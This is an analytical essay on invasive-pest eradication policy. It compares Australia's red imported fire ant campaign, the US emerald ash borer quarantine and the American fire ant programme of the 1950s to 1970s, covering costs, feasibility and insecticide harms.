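The ants had probably been in Brisbane since about 1992, nine years before anyone identified them. Ron Glanville, a former Queensland chief veterinary officer, argues that the first campaign came close to succeeding, that it had reduced the ants to a very low density by 2003, and that governments then withdrew money too early. In *Australia's response to red imported fire ants*, the second chapter of its inquiry report, the Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee accepts that early funding cuts contributed significantly to the ants' spread.

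Governments repeated the mistake in a milder form. Planners mapped the infestation in 2015, but large-scale treatment under the ten-year plan did not begin until 2018. By then ants were living outside the 480,000 hectares that the budget covered. By 2021 the control area had grown to 750,000 hectares. Scott-Orr and her colleagues concluded that the plan could neither eradicate nor contain the ants with the money it had. They still recommended eradication, with a larger budget and a different strategy. One of the three, Monica Gruber, disclosed that she also sat on the programme's scientific advisory group.

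The total cost from 2001 to 2027 is A$1.28 billion. The current four-year plan accounts for A$593 million of that, nearly as much as governments spent in the previous twenty-two years.

Supporters say the spending has slowed the ants' spread. The ants have spread by about 4.9 kilometres a year, against 48 in the United States and 80 in China, according to the Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews*. In 2021 they occupied only about 0.4 per cent of Queensland. The American rate is a weak baseline, because it comes from a 1978 study of Texas. The programme has also forecast that, without treatment, the ants would have covered more than 20 per cent of mainland Australia by 2021. A half-circle extending inland from Brisbane, with a radius growing by 48 kilometres a year, would cover about 19 per cent after twenty years, so the forecast probably uses the same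 American rate and adds little independent support. Still, even if the ants would have spread only twice as fast without treatment, the campaign has protected a great deal of land.

### Eradication or containment under another name

Critics say that Australia is paying for containment and calling it eradication, and the budget partly supports this. The A$593 million budgeted over four years averages A$148 million a year, slightly less than the minimum Scott-Orr and her colleagues estimated the national programme would need for containment alone. Planned spending rises to A$174.5 million in 2026–27, still below their lowest estimate for eradication.

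The money has also bought less treatment than planned. The engineering consultancy GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) found that crews spent the whole treatment budget in 2024–25 but treated only 577,289 hectares, 71 per cent of the target. Treatment cost A$155 a hectare instead of the planned A$109. Wet weather caused some of the delays and gaps.

GHD gave the programme an amber rating, meaning that success appeared feasible but significant problems needed attention. The rating is little evidence of whether the ants can be eradicated, because the review's terms excluded technical feasibility, costs and benefits, and alternatives to eradication. GHD found that the programme had no full business case and was relying on the 2021 review instead. An official reply to a petition, published by the Queensland Parliament after November 2025, also cited the 2021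 review as evidence that eradication remained biologically feasible.

Joshua King, an ant biologist at the University of Central Florida, says in the Ipswich Tribune article *Top ant expert* that no eradication programme has ever stopped fire ants from establishing and spreading over large areas and long periods. He also criticised the Australian programme's decision to bait through the winter, since fire ants forage little below about 15°C. Programme staff replied that baits had worked within 12 weeks in their winter trials, but declined to show the newspaper the results.

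The programme's managers interpret the same years differently. Surveyors met their targets in 2024–25, which gave managers confidence that they were containing natural spread, according to the Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program National Management Group Communiqué* (2025). They were preparing to prove that some areas were free of ants and to move the treatment band inwards. Moving the band is the best practical test of the critics' charge, because an eradication programme should leave behind a growing area that no longer needs treatment, whereas a containment programme treats the edge indefinitely.

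The Queensland Government (2026) reported in July that aerial baiting inside the band had cut ant numbers by an average of 86 per cent in some of the most heavily infested areas. This is a good result for residents, but the surviving ants can breed, so it is suppression rather than eradication.

The 2032 target looks very tight. If the last areas need two years of treatment and five of surveillance, crews had to begin eradication treatment there by 2025. In 2026 they were still only suppressing ants in parts of Brisbane, Ipswich and Logan. Managers have since cut the bait rounds from six to four, which may save some time. Crews could conceivably kill the last colony by 2032, but on the standard schedule they could not prove it until several years later.

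New arrivals also complicate eradication. In late September 2026 inspectors found fire ants at a freight centre in Enfield, Sydney. The Queenslander's *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility* (2026) reported that nine sniffer dogs and 60 staff had found no more there, and that the ants were not linked to the Queensland outbreak. In November officials destroyed a nest in Auburn, another Sydney suburb, then found a wider infestation that included a colony with many queens. Experts thought the Auburn nest might have been there for a year and had come from a different source, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026). Australia therefore has to pay for eradication again each time ants arrive, as well as for the inspections that find them.

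### Smaller campaigns

Most of those repeat payments have been small, and most of the eradication attempts have worked. The Senate inquiry listed seven fire ant incursions that Australia had eliminated.

| Place | Found | Size | Eradication declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Brisbane | 2001 | 470 colonies over 8,300 hectares | 2012 |
| Yarwun, Gladstone | 2006 | 14 known colonies, over 1,000 hectares | 2010 |
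| Port of Gladstone | 2013 | 80 colonies over 4,600 hectares | 2016 |
| Port Botany, Sydney | 2014 | 1 colony | 2016 |
| Port of Brisbane | 2016 | At least 1 colony | 2019 |
| Brisbane Airport | 2016 | 1 colony | 2019 |
| Port of Fremantle | 2019 | Over 3,500 premises inspected | 2023 |

These successes are evidence that the methods can kill every ant in an area. They are weaker evidence that the methods can do so in south-east Queensland, where the control area in 2021 was ninety times as large as the biggest infestation on the list. Seven of the eight campaigns have succeeded, but the unfinished one has taken most of the money.

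The United States has a similar record with the spongy moth. Since 1967 agencies have eliminated isolated colonies in 26 states, far from the moth's main range. One of the largest was in Lane County, Oregon, where traps caught about 19,000 moths in 1984. The following year, crews sprayed more than 200,000 acres with the bacterial insecticide Btk, and they eventually eradicated the colony. New colonies keep appearing, so these eradications depend on continued trapping.

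Eradication can also work against an insect established in a large city, as it did against the Asian longhorned beetle in Chicago. The beetle's larvae bore into maples and other hardwoods and kill them. After residents of Brooklyn noticed damaged trees in 1996, inspectors found further infestations in Chicago, New Jersey and Massachusetts. Crews examined trees one by one, felled and chipped the infested ones, and removed nearby host trees or injected them with insecticide. Officials declared Chicago free of the beetle in 2008, ten years after finding it there, and New Jersey in 2013. Eradication has taken much longer around Worcester, Massachusetts, where the beetle had spread for years before its discovery in 2008. The beetle suits eradication because adults often stay on or near the tree they emerged from, whereas a fire ant queen can fly beyond the treated area in an afternoon.

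In Far North Queensland, crews have cleared yellow crazy ants from more than 1,255 hectares, according to 4CA's *Yellow Crazy Ant eradication milestone highlights need for continued federal funding* (2026). An independent review found that eradication there was still achievable, provided funding continued.

Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns against Alien Species?*, gathered 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, about half of which had succeeded. Campaigns succeeded more often in greenhouses and other man-made habitats, and when they began within four years of someone noticing the problem. Tobin and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, compiled 672 campaigns against insects and their relatives in 91 countries. Success depended on the size of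 the infested area, how easily surveyors could detect the species, how they looked for it and what it fed on. Spending did not predict success, mainly because the largest infestations cost the most.

Success rates from collections like these are probably too high. An agency that eliminates a pest has every reason to publish the result, while an abandoned attempt may leave only a few budget papers or continue under the name of containment. Suppose half of 200 campaigns succeed, and researchers find records of 90 per cent of the successes but only 50 per cent of the failures. They would count 90 successes and 50 failures, and report a success rate of 64 per cent. Findings about which factors predict success are more reliable than the rates, but they could also mislead if large failures are better documented than small ones.

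### Deciding when to stop

Critics usually complain that nobody ends eradication campaigns. There have been plenty of chances to end the fire ant campaign. According to the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's chronology, a 2002 review advised switching to containment if the ants were still there in 2004. The ants were still there, but the campaign continued. Susan Hester, a biosecurity economist, told the Senate inquiry that the money had become "an entrenched budgetary item".

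Australia has a formal procedure for ending an eradication campaign. National agreements commit governments to share the cost of responding to new pests and diseases, and the agreements for plant pests and animal diseases also include the affected industries. The parties pay for eradication only while a national management group judges it technically feasible and worth the cost. If the group decides eradication is no longer feasible, the parties can agree to fund a *transition to management*, a limited period in which they wind down eradication and help people prepare to live with the pest.

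Australia used this procedure against the varroa mite, a parasite of honey bees. Inspectors found it in hives at the Port of Newcastle in June 2022, and crews began destroying hives around each infested site. During 2023 they found mites in new areas, including some where beekeepers had moved hives for crop pollination. In September 2023, after fifteen months of attempted eradication, the management group decided that eradication was no longer technically feasible. Governments and industry then moved to a transition programme that tried to slow the mite's spread and trained beekeepers to control it.

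The fire ant campaign began before the agreement that now covers environmental pests, but it follows similar rules. Its plan sets *risk triggers*, conditions that would lead officials to reconsider whether eradication is feasible. A contingency group prepares options for switching to management or containment, including how to pay for them and explain them to the public. The National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2025) has also had to respond to the Queensland Audit Office, which asked for periodic independent assessments of feasibility.

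The triggers are hard for outsiders to judge because the full plan is confidential. GHD also found that the thresholds for action needed to be clearer. The committee responsible for independent advice on risk had held only two formal meetings since it was set up in 2024, and some people GHD interviewed thought it existed "for tick-boxing purposes".

One plausible trigger may already have been met. Scott-Orr and colleagues believed that if the ants moved out of south-east Queensland, all hope of eradication would be lost. Officials found them across the state border at Murwillumbah in November 2023, and further south at Wardell in January 2024. They treated both as outlying infestations to eliminate. This is defensible if the panel meant a permanent population outside the region and not a few nests that arrived with freight, but it did not say how many nests would count.

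The programme has promised to review in 2026–27 whether eradication by 2032 is still feasible. The current funding ends in 2027, so governments will have to decide at about the same time whether to pay for another plan.

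## The case for acceptance: emerald ash borer

The case for accepting the emerald ash borer is that nobody could find it early enough to stop it. The United States abandoned eradication around 2006, after crews had felled hundreds of thousands of ash trees. It kept federal restrictions on moving ash wood until 14 January 2021, then put their funding into reducing the damage.

Delay is also worth less against this beetle than against the spongy moth. A county that gets the moth ten years late avoids one or two outbreaks entirely. The ash borer usually kills a tree within two to four years, and delay only postpones that loss. A town that gets the beetle ten years late has ten more years of shade but still has to pay to fell its dead trees, unless someone has found a better way to protect ash in the meantime.

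### A beetle that stays hidden

Female borers lay tiny eggs in cracks in the bark, and the larvae spend most of their lives tunnelling under it. The tunnels cut off the tree's water and nutrients, but the branches do not start dying until at least a year after the attack. The adults are small enough to fit on a penny, and the holes they leave in the bark are easy to miss.

The beetle had been killing trees around Detroit for years before anyone identified it. *Invasive Forest Pests* (2006), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes the missed chances to find it. Observers blamed the damage on a native borer and a disease called ash yellows. State forest officials were watching state-owned forests, not suburbs. Agricultural inspectors examined trees in autumn, when the adults had stopped flying, and overlooked the exit holes. In June 2002 state and university officials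 realised that a foreign insect was responsible and sent a specimen to an expert in Slovakia. By then the beetle, which had been in Michigan since about the early 1990s, had infested thousands of square miles.

No known ash borer pheromone works over long distances, so surveyors have never had a trap as good as the spongy moth's pheromone trap. Michigan State University (2012) warned that a new colony usually grows for four years or more before the trees visibly decline. Six years after a colony starts, beetles probably live at least two miles beyond the area where surveys can detect them. The main alternative to looking for dying branches was to *girdle* an ash by stripping a band of bark from its trunk. The injured tree gives off scents that may attract egg-laying females, and crews later fell and peel it to look for larvae. Michigan used 10,500 of these trees in 2005, but even the densest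 grid had only about one per square mile.

### The attempt at eradication

Federal officials got conflicting advice. In the summer of 2002 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the agriculture department's pest agency, consulted an advisory group, which thought the beetle was already too widespread to eradicate and recommended slowing its spread while researchers looked for better methods. That October a panel of scientists called for urgent action to contain, reduce and ultimately eradicate the beetle, with Canada's cooperation, because North America might otherwise lose its ash trees.

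In the end, APHIS largely left the heavily infested south-east of Michigan alone and tried to keep the beetle inside the state's Lower Peninsula by defending three "gateways": the border with Ohio and Indiana, the Straits of Mackinac to the north, and the St. Clair River, which separates Michigan from Ontario. It still aimed to eradicate the beetle in Ohio and Indiana.

When surveyors found an infested tree in an outlying area, crews cut down every ash within half a mile, then chipped and burned the wood. They had to finish by about May, when the adults emerge. At thirteen outlying sites in Michigan, they removed more than 216,000 trees for nearly $6 million (Bossenbroek, Croskey and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating the Economic Costs and Benefits of Slowing the Spread of Emerald Ash Borer*). At that price, about $28 a tree, felling the estimated 850 million ash in Michigan's forests would have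 cost nearly $24 billion, so the method was only feasible for small colonies.

The felling mostly failed against those too. New colonies kept appearing, and Bossenbroek and colleagues note that agencies did very little to assess whether the felling had worked. A half-mile circle misses many of the beetles from an older colony if they live two miles beyond the area where anyone can detect them. Canadian managers tried a much larger circle in 2003, cutting down all the ash within 10 kilometres of an infestation in Ontario, but in 2004 surveyors found more colonies just outside the cleared zone. Those colonies had probably started before the felling, given how long colonies stay hidden.

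Money ran short at the same time. In 2005 APHIS estimated that eradication would cost $384 million by 2018. It wanted $43 million for 2005 and $34 million for 2006 but received $23.8 million and $10 million, and emergency money often arrived after the best season for felling. By the winter of 2005–06 Michigan had cleared, or begun to clear, 3 of the 15 infested sites in its northern and southern gateways. Ohio had cleared 6 of 11 sites and Indiana 2 of 8. Indiana stopped requiring or paying for felling in January 2006 because its state entomologist considered new infestations almost impossible to detect. In February Ohio limited felling to its most distant colonies.

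GAO attributed the failure to the beetle's biology, its late discovery, quarantines that were hard to enforce, the lack of an affordable way to kill it without destroying trees, and insufficient funding. Funding probably mattered least. The campaign against the Asian longhorned beetle was also short of money, but it was clearing whole districts because that beetle is easy to see and seldom flies far. With its full budget, APHIS might have cleared every ash borer site on its list, but undiscovered colonies would have kept spreading. None of the twelve people GAO interviewed about the ash borer thought eradication was possible with the knowledge and effort of the time.

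### Ending the federal quarantine

The federal quarantine began in October 2003 with 13 Michigan counties. It restricted the movement of ash trees, ash logs and hardwood firewood out of infested areas into other states. By 2018 it covered more than 1,100 counties, over a quarter of the contiguous United States, and APHIS had never released any area from it. APHIS proposed ending the quarantine that September. The agency received 146 comments, 25 of which supported the proposal as written, and adopted the proposal unchanged in December 2020.

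APHIS's *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020) explains why the agency ended its quarantine. Federal law let the agency control only commercial movement between states. The agency could not stop families from taking firewood to campsites, dealers from selling infested logs elsewhere in the same state, or the beetle from flying. Surveyors typically found a colony at least three to five years after it started, so officials drew each new boundary too late. The area they had to regulate kept growing while their resources shrank.

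APHIS could not concentrate only on the edge, either. It explained in its public Q&A, *Proposed Rule to Deregulate the Domestic Emerald Ash Borer Quarantine*, that it still had to issue permits, visit sites and investigate violations throughout the quarantined area. It had already relaxed the rules in 2012 by letting businesses move ash freely within the continuous block of infested counties, and the beetle had kept spreading.

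| Objection to the 2020 rule | APHIS's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the quarantine's full effect on spread | Growth from 13 counties to over 1,100 is enough to show that it failed |
| Only people are likely to carry the beetle across the Great Plains and the Rocky Mountains | It might reach western states sooner without federal rules, but nobody can say how much sooner, and those states can make their own rules |
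| A patchwork of state rules will be hard for shippers to follow | State regulators have a common template for firewood rules |
| Ash has cultural, religious and economic importance for tribal nations | The agency helped train nine tribes to survey for the beetle and choose trees to protect |
| Nobody has shown that parasitic wasps stop the beetle from spreading | The agency never said they did; they protect young ash where the beetle already lives |

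The reply about the number of counties is weak because a quarantine can fail to stop the beetle and still slow it. The spongy moth's front has also advanced since 2000, so Slow the Spread would fail the same test. Elsewhere in the rule, APHIS accepted that the quarantine may have slowed the beetle and that any delay would now end. It listed the costs to communities when the beetle arrives but gave no total for the cost of an earlier arrival. Most of the rule's headline saving of $18.8 million a year is money that sawmills, pallet makers and firewood dealers would no longer spend on treating wood.

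APHIS had a better argument, which was that it could spend more of its money on biological control. In 2017 and 2018 it spent about $7.5 million a year on the beetle, but only about a fifth of that went to biological control. A quarantine needs inspectors for as long as it lasts, whereas wasps, once established, keep killing beetles without further spending and can follow them into woods that no inspector visits.

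### How the beetle travels

A quarantine's value depends on how fast the beetle would spread without human help. APHIS argued that a mated female can fly up to 12.5 miles a day and live for six weeks, so a few might travel more than 100 miles. This extreme case rests partly on flight-mill tests, in which a tethered insect flies in circles. The North Dakota Forest Service's *Emerald ash borer detected again in Cass County* (2026) puts unaided flight at no more than a mile or two. Field populations can also spread slowly at first. Mercader, McCullough and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating local spread of recently established emerald ash borer, Agrilus planipennis, infestations*, measured 1.2 to 1.7 kilometres a year at one site in Michigan and 0.4 to 0.7 at a smaller, probably younger one.

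People seem to account for much of the difference. In Ohio, about half of all girdled survey trees, but about three-quarters of the infested ones, stood within 2 kilometres of a highway. Bossenbroek and colleagues also modelled the beetle's advance across one Ohio county by natural spread alone. The model matched the actual advance only if the beetles multiplied hundreds of times as fast as published estimates for two other insect pests, so they concluded that people drive even local spread. Late discovery may exaggerate this result, since a colony that goes unnoticed for four years seems to have arrived suddenly.

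This evidence weakens APHIS's argument about flight but strengthens its argument about the law. If people carry most of the beetles, a quarantine could slow the spread considerably, but only if it covers those people. Many are campers and homeowners with a few logs in the car, whom state rules can cover but the federal rules did not.

### Slowing the death of ash

By 2010 some entomologists had settled on a more modest aim than eradication, which was to slow the death of ash trees. Poland and McCullough (2010), in *SLAM*, called the early eradication attempts expensive and generally unsuccessful, and described a pilot project, SLow Ash Mortality (SLAM). It ran in Michigan's Upper Peninsula from 2008 to 2012 and eventually covered more than 750 square kilometres. Each year crews girdled between 444 and 855 ash trees. Some served as traps, which crews destroy before the larvae mature. Crews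 also injected fewer than 360 roadside trees a year with emamectin benzoate, an insecticide that spreads through the tree.

*Developing and integrating tactics to slow ash (Oleaceae) mortality* (McCullough, Mercader and Siegert, 2015) reports that both treatments slowed the growth of the beetle population, though they reached only a tiny fraction of the ash in the area. In the paper's simulations, injecting trees worked better than girdling them, and harvesting ash to reduce the beetle's food supply worked worst. This suggests that crews could have done more good by injecting trees than by felling them, had the insecticide been affordable at the time, although the simulations did not directly test the earlier policy of felling every ash around a colony.

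Mercader, McCullough and colleagues monitored more than 1,000 untreated ash trees in the project area for *Evaluation of the potential use of a systematic insecticide and girdled trees* (2015). Beetle density fell around the treated trees, and nearby ash also benefited. The number of injected trees mattered more than their size, so managers may get more from treating many ordinary trees than a few large ones.

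SLAM is good evidence that managers can suppress the beetle locally, but weak evidence that they can contain it. Crews had injected only 587 trees by 2011, too few to change the speed of spread detectably. Girdled trees may have slowed the beetle's movement out of the area, but only modelling suggested this.

### What a delay is worth

Dead ash trees cost cities and homeowners a great deal. *Cost of potential emerald ash borer damage in U.S. communities, 2009–2019* (Kovacs, Haight and colleagues, 2010) simulated ten years of spread across 25 states. It predicted that communities would have to treat, or remove and replace, more than 17 million trees, at a discounted cost of $10.7 billion, or about $630 a tree. Including developed land outside those communities nearly doubled the total.

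A second study, *The influence of satellite populations of emerald ash borer* (Kovacs, Mercader and colleagues, 2011), estimated how much of that cost better control could postpone. With no programme to slow the beetle, the cost for 2010 to 2020 was $12.5 billion. If fewer isolated colonies had started between 2005 and 2010, communities would have postponed $1.0 billion to $7.4 billion of it. Slowing the growth of the colonies that existed in 2009 would have postponed only $0.1 billion to $0.7 billion. The most expensive colonies were far from the main infestation and close to large cities. On these figures, preventing new isolated colonies is worth much more than slowing existing ones, which favours a quarantine over a project like SLAM.

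Delaying a cost saves less than avoiding it, though. At a 5 per cent discount rate, delaying a $1 billion cost by five years is worth about $216 million. The scenarios also do not show that any real programme could have prevented those colonies.

By a rough calculation, the federal quarantine had to delay tree costs only briefly to justify its expense. It cost about $25 million a year, including $18.8 million for businesses and about $6 million in federal spending, excluding biological control. If $2 billion of tree costs still lay ahead in 2021, each year of quarantine had to postpone them by about three months to pay for itself. If $10 billion lay ahead, less than three weeks would have been enough. Known infestations covered only about 27 per cent of the native ash range in 2020, so large costs may well have remained, although much of that range is forest where nobody pays to remove dead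 trees.

Acceptance also saves the federal government money, but its pest budget doesn't include the costs that fall on others. Bossenbroek and colleagues estimated that losing all its ash would cost Ohio about $58 million a year, with households paying $52 million of that to remove trees.

### Wasps and surviving trees

APHIS breeds four species of tiny stingless wasp from the beetle's native range at a laboratory in Brighton, Michigan. One lays its eggs in the beetle's eggs, and the other three attack its larvae. By 2018 the agency had released wasps in 25 states and found their offspring in as many as 18 of them. Finding offspring shows that the wasps breed in the wild, but not that they save trees.

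The best evidence of protection is for young ash. Studies by the agriculture department suggested that where the wasp *Tetrastichus planipennisi* had established itself, it and native woodpeckers could together greatly reduce the beetle population after the main outbreak. Mature trees are harder to protect. APHIS began releasing *Spathius galinae*, a Russian wasp that can reach larvae through thick bark, only in 2015, and by 2018 it was breeding in some northern states. APHIS was also exploring whether insecticide could keep large city trees alive until the wasps took hold.

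Wasps cannot replace a quarantine because they need the beetle to breed, so managers can release them only after it has arrived. They also do not seem to have changed the outlook for mature city trees. In August 2026, officials in Washington State were still warning that towns could lose 90 to 100 per cent of their ash within 10 to 12 years if they did nothing (Ford, 2026, *Invasive beetle that has wiped out millions of ash trees*).

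Some of the money was also meant for *lingering ash*, the few trees that survive where the beetle has killed most others. If their survival is partly inherited, breeders could use them to produce more resistant trees. In 2020 APHIS still treated this as a research question, but it kept the option of moving money from wasps to lingering ash if the trees proved a better investment. Breeding is slow because researchers must grow each generation and expose it to the beetle before they know which trees to keep.

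Federal surveys shrank. APHIS stopped paying for trapping in 2019 and offered states its remaining traps until they ran out. By then the public was already reporting the vast majority of new infestations.

### The beetle since 2021

By July 2026 the beetle had reached 37 states, according to the North Dakota Forest Service, two more than when APHIS published its rule. In August it was detected in Washington, when two people passing through the city of Vancouver found a beetle on their windscreen. About two weeks later the state banned the movement of untreated firewood. WSU Urban Forest Health Lab's *Emerald ash borer detected in Washington State* (2026) dates the find to 3 August. The laboratory has since reported the beetle in Walla Walla County, more than 300 kilometres to the east.

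The end of the federal quarantine does not explain the western outbreaks well. Surveyors found the first West Coast infestation at Forest Grove, Oregon, in 2022. If it had been growing unnoticed for the usual three to five years, the beetle arrived between about 2017 and 2019, while the quarantine was still in force. Washington's beetles may have come later, but nobody has shown how they got there.

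In the Midwest, the beetle has been spreading into counties it had not yet reached. The Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *Emerald Ash Borer Updates for Minnesota* (2026) reported in May that 60 of the state's 87 counties were infested, including six added to the list in 2025.

Maine still has a state quarantine, on the view that slower spread gives towns and forest owners time to prepare. The state expanded the quarantined area in 2026, and *Updates on Emerald Ash Borer in Maine* (2026) lists 16 newly infested municipalities that year. One was Bangor, which has drawn up a plan for its street trees that other towns can copy. Another was Benedicta, where a logger reported a suspicious tree far from any known infestation. PenBay Pilot's *Latest detection of emerald ash borer is far removed from any area* reported that someone had probably carried infested wood out of the quarantined area.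 State rules also fail to stop some infested wood from being moved, though this case does not show how much they have stopped.

### Giving up sooner or later

Accepting the beetle in 2002 would have saved most of the $93.5 million that APHIS had available to fight it from 2002 to 2006. That sum is small compared with the bills for dead trees. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the campaign would have paid for itself by postponing $1 billion of those bills for two years. It may have achieved this, but nobody measured the delay.

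The time lost by persisting with the quarantine may have mattered more than the money spent on it. In its budget request for 2013, APHIS described biological control as the most promising way to manage the beetle over the long term. Five years later it was still spending four-fifths of its ash borer money on other things. If it had moved the money in 2013, wasps might now be protecting young ash in more places. This is the best argument that the agency should have given up the quarantine sooner, at least in the states where the beetle was already widespread.

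Giving up later would probably have saved few trees in those states. It might have helped in places the beetle had not reached, where preventing a single new introduction can protect a city for years. Some commenters asked APHIS to keep the federal rules only for firewood. The agency replied that enforcing them would still cost money, that northern producers could not heat-treat firewood in winter, and that the rules would still not cover campers. These are real difficulties, but APHIS never compared the cost of a firewood rule with the value of the delay it might bring.

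A city with a few years' warning of the beetle can stop planting ash, decide which trees are worth injecting, and replace the others gradually instead of paying to remove them all at once. Before the beetle arrived, Washington's agencies wrote a management guide and a handbook to help local governments detect and respond to tree pests.

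## The case for acceptance: fire ants in the United States

Fire ants build mounds that are easy to see, and by the early 1960s American agencies had a bait that killed almost every colony in treated areas. The agencies still failed to eradicate the ants because new queens kept flying in from untreated land. The case for accepting fire ants is that the insecticides cleared them only temporarily and did lasting harm.

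### The federal campaign

The campaign covered both the red imported fire ant and the black imported fire ant (*Solenopsis richteri*), which had arrived at Mobile first, in about 1918. According to Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* (2013), fire ants advanced only 4 or 5 miles a year in the 1930s and 1940s, mostly through mating flights. In the 1950s nurseries shipped plants with queens hidden in the soil to the new suburbs, and by 1957 the red ant lived in most southern states.

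That autumn Congress authorised a joint programme with the states. *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) describes its objective as containing the ants within their existing range. Officials soon began planning for eventual eradication. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Imported Fire Ant* (1963) sets out a plan in which crews would eliminate outlying colonies first and suppress the ants in the main infestation.

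Crews began with heptachlor and dieldrin, long-lasting insecticides that kill ants on contact, at 2 pounds an acre. In 1962 they switched to mirex, mixed with soybean oil and ground corncob. Mirex kills slowly enough for worker ants to feed it to the queen before they die. An acre needed 3.4 grams of it, less than half a per cent of the original heptachlor dose.

Reviewers soon doubted that the campaign could succeed. In 1965 the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, found that infested land had grown by 11 million acres while the government spent $24.7 million. In 1967 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that eradication was not feasible, and would be unwise even if it were. Both findings appear in *Fire Ant Eradication Program* (1975), the record of a House Committee on Agriculture hearing on the campaign.

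The agriculture department responded with a trial on 2 million acres in Georgia, and by 1969 it reported that the ants there were gone. But the Environmental Defense Fund sued over mirex in 1970, and the department cut back to one treatment a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then restricted spraying from aircraft. In June 1975 the department withdrew from the joint programme, arguing that it could not eradicate the ants under those limits. The EPA cancelled mirex's registration in 1978, according to Williams in *The Development of Toxic Baits*.

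The department's accounts for 1958 to 1975 add up to about $131 million, including $55 million from the states. Crews treated 129 million acres, counting repeat treatments. Infested land grew from 26 million acres in 1959 to between 126 and 133 million in 1975.

### Why the ants came back

The bait itself worked very well. Banks, Lofgren and colleagues (1964), in *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies*, counted 750 colonies on 33 observation plots before aircraft treated the surrounding 960 acres, and one colony eight months later.

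New queens are harder to kill because they don't leave the nest to look for food, so they don't encounter the bait. A newly mated queen lands between 1 and 12 miles from her old mound, digs a small chamber, seals herself inside and raises her first workers there. By the department's 1963 figures, those workers take 25 to 36 days to develop from eggs, while the bait lasts only two or three days. A queen that lands a week before treatment will usually survive it. In many areas the ants mate almost all year, so crews could not wait for the mating flights to end.

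Queens also fly in from neighbouring land after treatment. A square block of 2 million acres, the size of the Georgia trial, is about 56 miles across. Roughly two-thirds of it lies within 12 miles of an edge, close enough for queens from outside to reach in a single flight. Larger blocks take longer to refill, but their edges still need defending. Trucks carrying nursery plants, soil or hay can also bring queens into the middle.

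Newer baits have not solved this problem. In *Temporal Changes in a Red Imported Fire Ant Colony Classification System*, Callcott and Collins (1992) treated a Mississippi site with fenoxycarb, a growth regulator. Three months later their index of the ant population had fallen by 98.9 per cent, but new colonies then appeared and grew to full size.

Broad treatment can leave land more open to fire ants than before. Many baits also kill native ants, which compete with fire ants for food and eat newly mated queens. The University of Tennessee warns that within a year or two of the last treatment, land may become more heavily infested than it was originally. The loss of native ants plausibly helped fire ants spread, but how much is hard to measure because fire ants were also spreading into untreated land.

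### What eradication would have required

J. Phil Campbell, the department's under secretary and a former Georgia agriculture commissioner, told the 1975 hearing that eradicating fire ants would be the easiest campaign of his career. He wanted three treatments within 10 to 15 months, so that later rounds would kill colonies founded by queens the first had missed. He estimated that each treatment would cost about 60 cents an acre and that the total, with some mopping up, would be $2 an acre, or $266 million for 133 million acres.

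The price was modest, but treating every infested acre three times would have meant spraying about 400 million acres in total. Crews had never treated more than 14.5 million acres in a year, so at that pace the job would have taken 28 years. To finish in five, they would have had to work more than five times as fast.

Crews would also have had to treat nearly all the infested land. Suppose it held 20 colonies an acre, or about 2.7 billion colonies. If each treatment left one colony in 750 alive, as in the 1964 test, three treatments would leave about six colonies in the whole South. But if crews missed 1 per cent of the land, about 27 million colonies would survive on it, however often they treated the rest. The EPA's scientific advisers wanted crews to leave out estuaries, wildlife refuges and dense forest. John Quarles, the agency's deputy administrator, thought eradication had no chance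 unless crews treated wooded and coastal land too.

States also had to pay their shares at the same time. Campbell admitted that this had never happened, because some legislatures would not spend money until the ants became a serious local problem. By then there was much more land to treat.

Georgia was his best evidence that eradication could work. Crews there cleared an area around Savannah, and it stayed clear for several years. He showed the committee maps in which the ants retreated to the south-western corner of the state by 1971, then spread further than ever after the change to one treatment a year. But the Savannah infestation was an isolated patch, so it was more like the small outbreaks that Australia has eliminated than the continuous infestation across the South.

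The restrictions cannot explain most of the national spread either. The department had already put the infested area at 126 million acres in March 1971, more than a year before the EPA's first restrictions took effect. The ants gained 107 million acres between 1959 and 1975, only about 7 million of them after March 1971. In Campbell's defence, the department had not used three treatments across the whole South before 1971. Nobody tested his full plan, and the Georgia trial shows only that crews could clear a large area for a few years.

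### The harm done by the insecticides

Heptachlor also killed blackbirds, quail, geese, frogs, crabs, fish, dogs and cats. Sports Illustrated's *The Deadly Spray* (1960) said the fire ant campaign had brought mass pesticide use to public attention, two years before Rachel Carson attacked the campaign in *Silent Spring*. In 1963 the department conceded that wildlife had died in the early years, but described the losses as temporary and never extensive. By then it had reduced the heptachlor dose to two applications of a quarter of a pound.

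Mirex posed a different hazard because it hardly breaks down. Animals store it in their fat, and predators accumulate it from their prey. A single particle of bait killed or paralysed 84 per cent of the blue crabs exposed to it in one laboratory test and 50 per cent in another. Researchers in South Carolina found no mirex in crabs before treatment, but afterwards found it in 31 per cent of their samples, including some from six or seven miles outside the treated area.

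Nautilus, drawing on a book by the ant biologist Walter Tschinkel, reports that between 24 and 33 per cent of Southerners also had mirex in their tissues. Mirex caused liver tumours in rats and mice. Eisler (1985), in *Mirex Hazards to Fish, Wildlife, and Invertebrates*, a review for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, expected it to remain available to living things for at least 12 years, and cited estimates as long as 600 years. Some of the contamination came from industry rather than the ant campaign, since manufacturers also used mirex as a flame retardant and factory waste polluted Lake Ontario.

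Accounts of the campaign often exaggerate how much mirex it used. Nautilus gives a figure of more than 143 million pounds, but that must be the weight of the bait. Crews treated about 140 million acres between 1962 and 1978, so this comes to about a pound an acre, close to the usual application rate for bait. A pound of pure mirex an acre would have been more than 130 times the department's standard dose. Time's *Fighting the Fire Ant* described a plan to use bait containing 0.3 per cent mirex. That was the strongest bait in common use, so the campaign spread at most about 430,000 pounds of mirex. Small doses still mattered because mirex lasts so long and builds up in animals.

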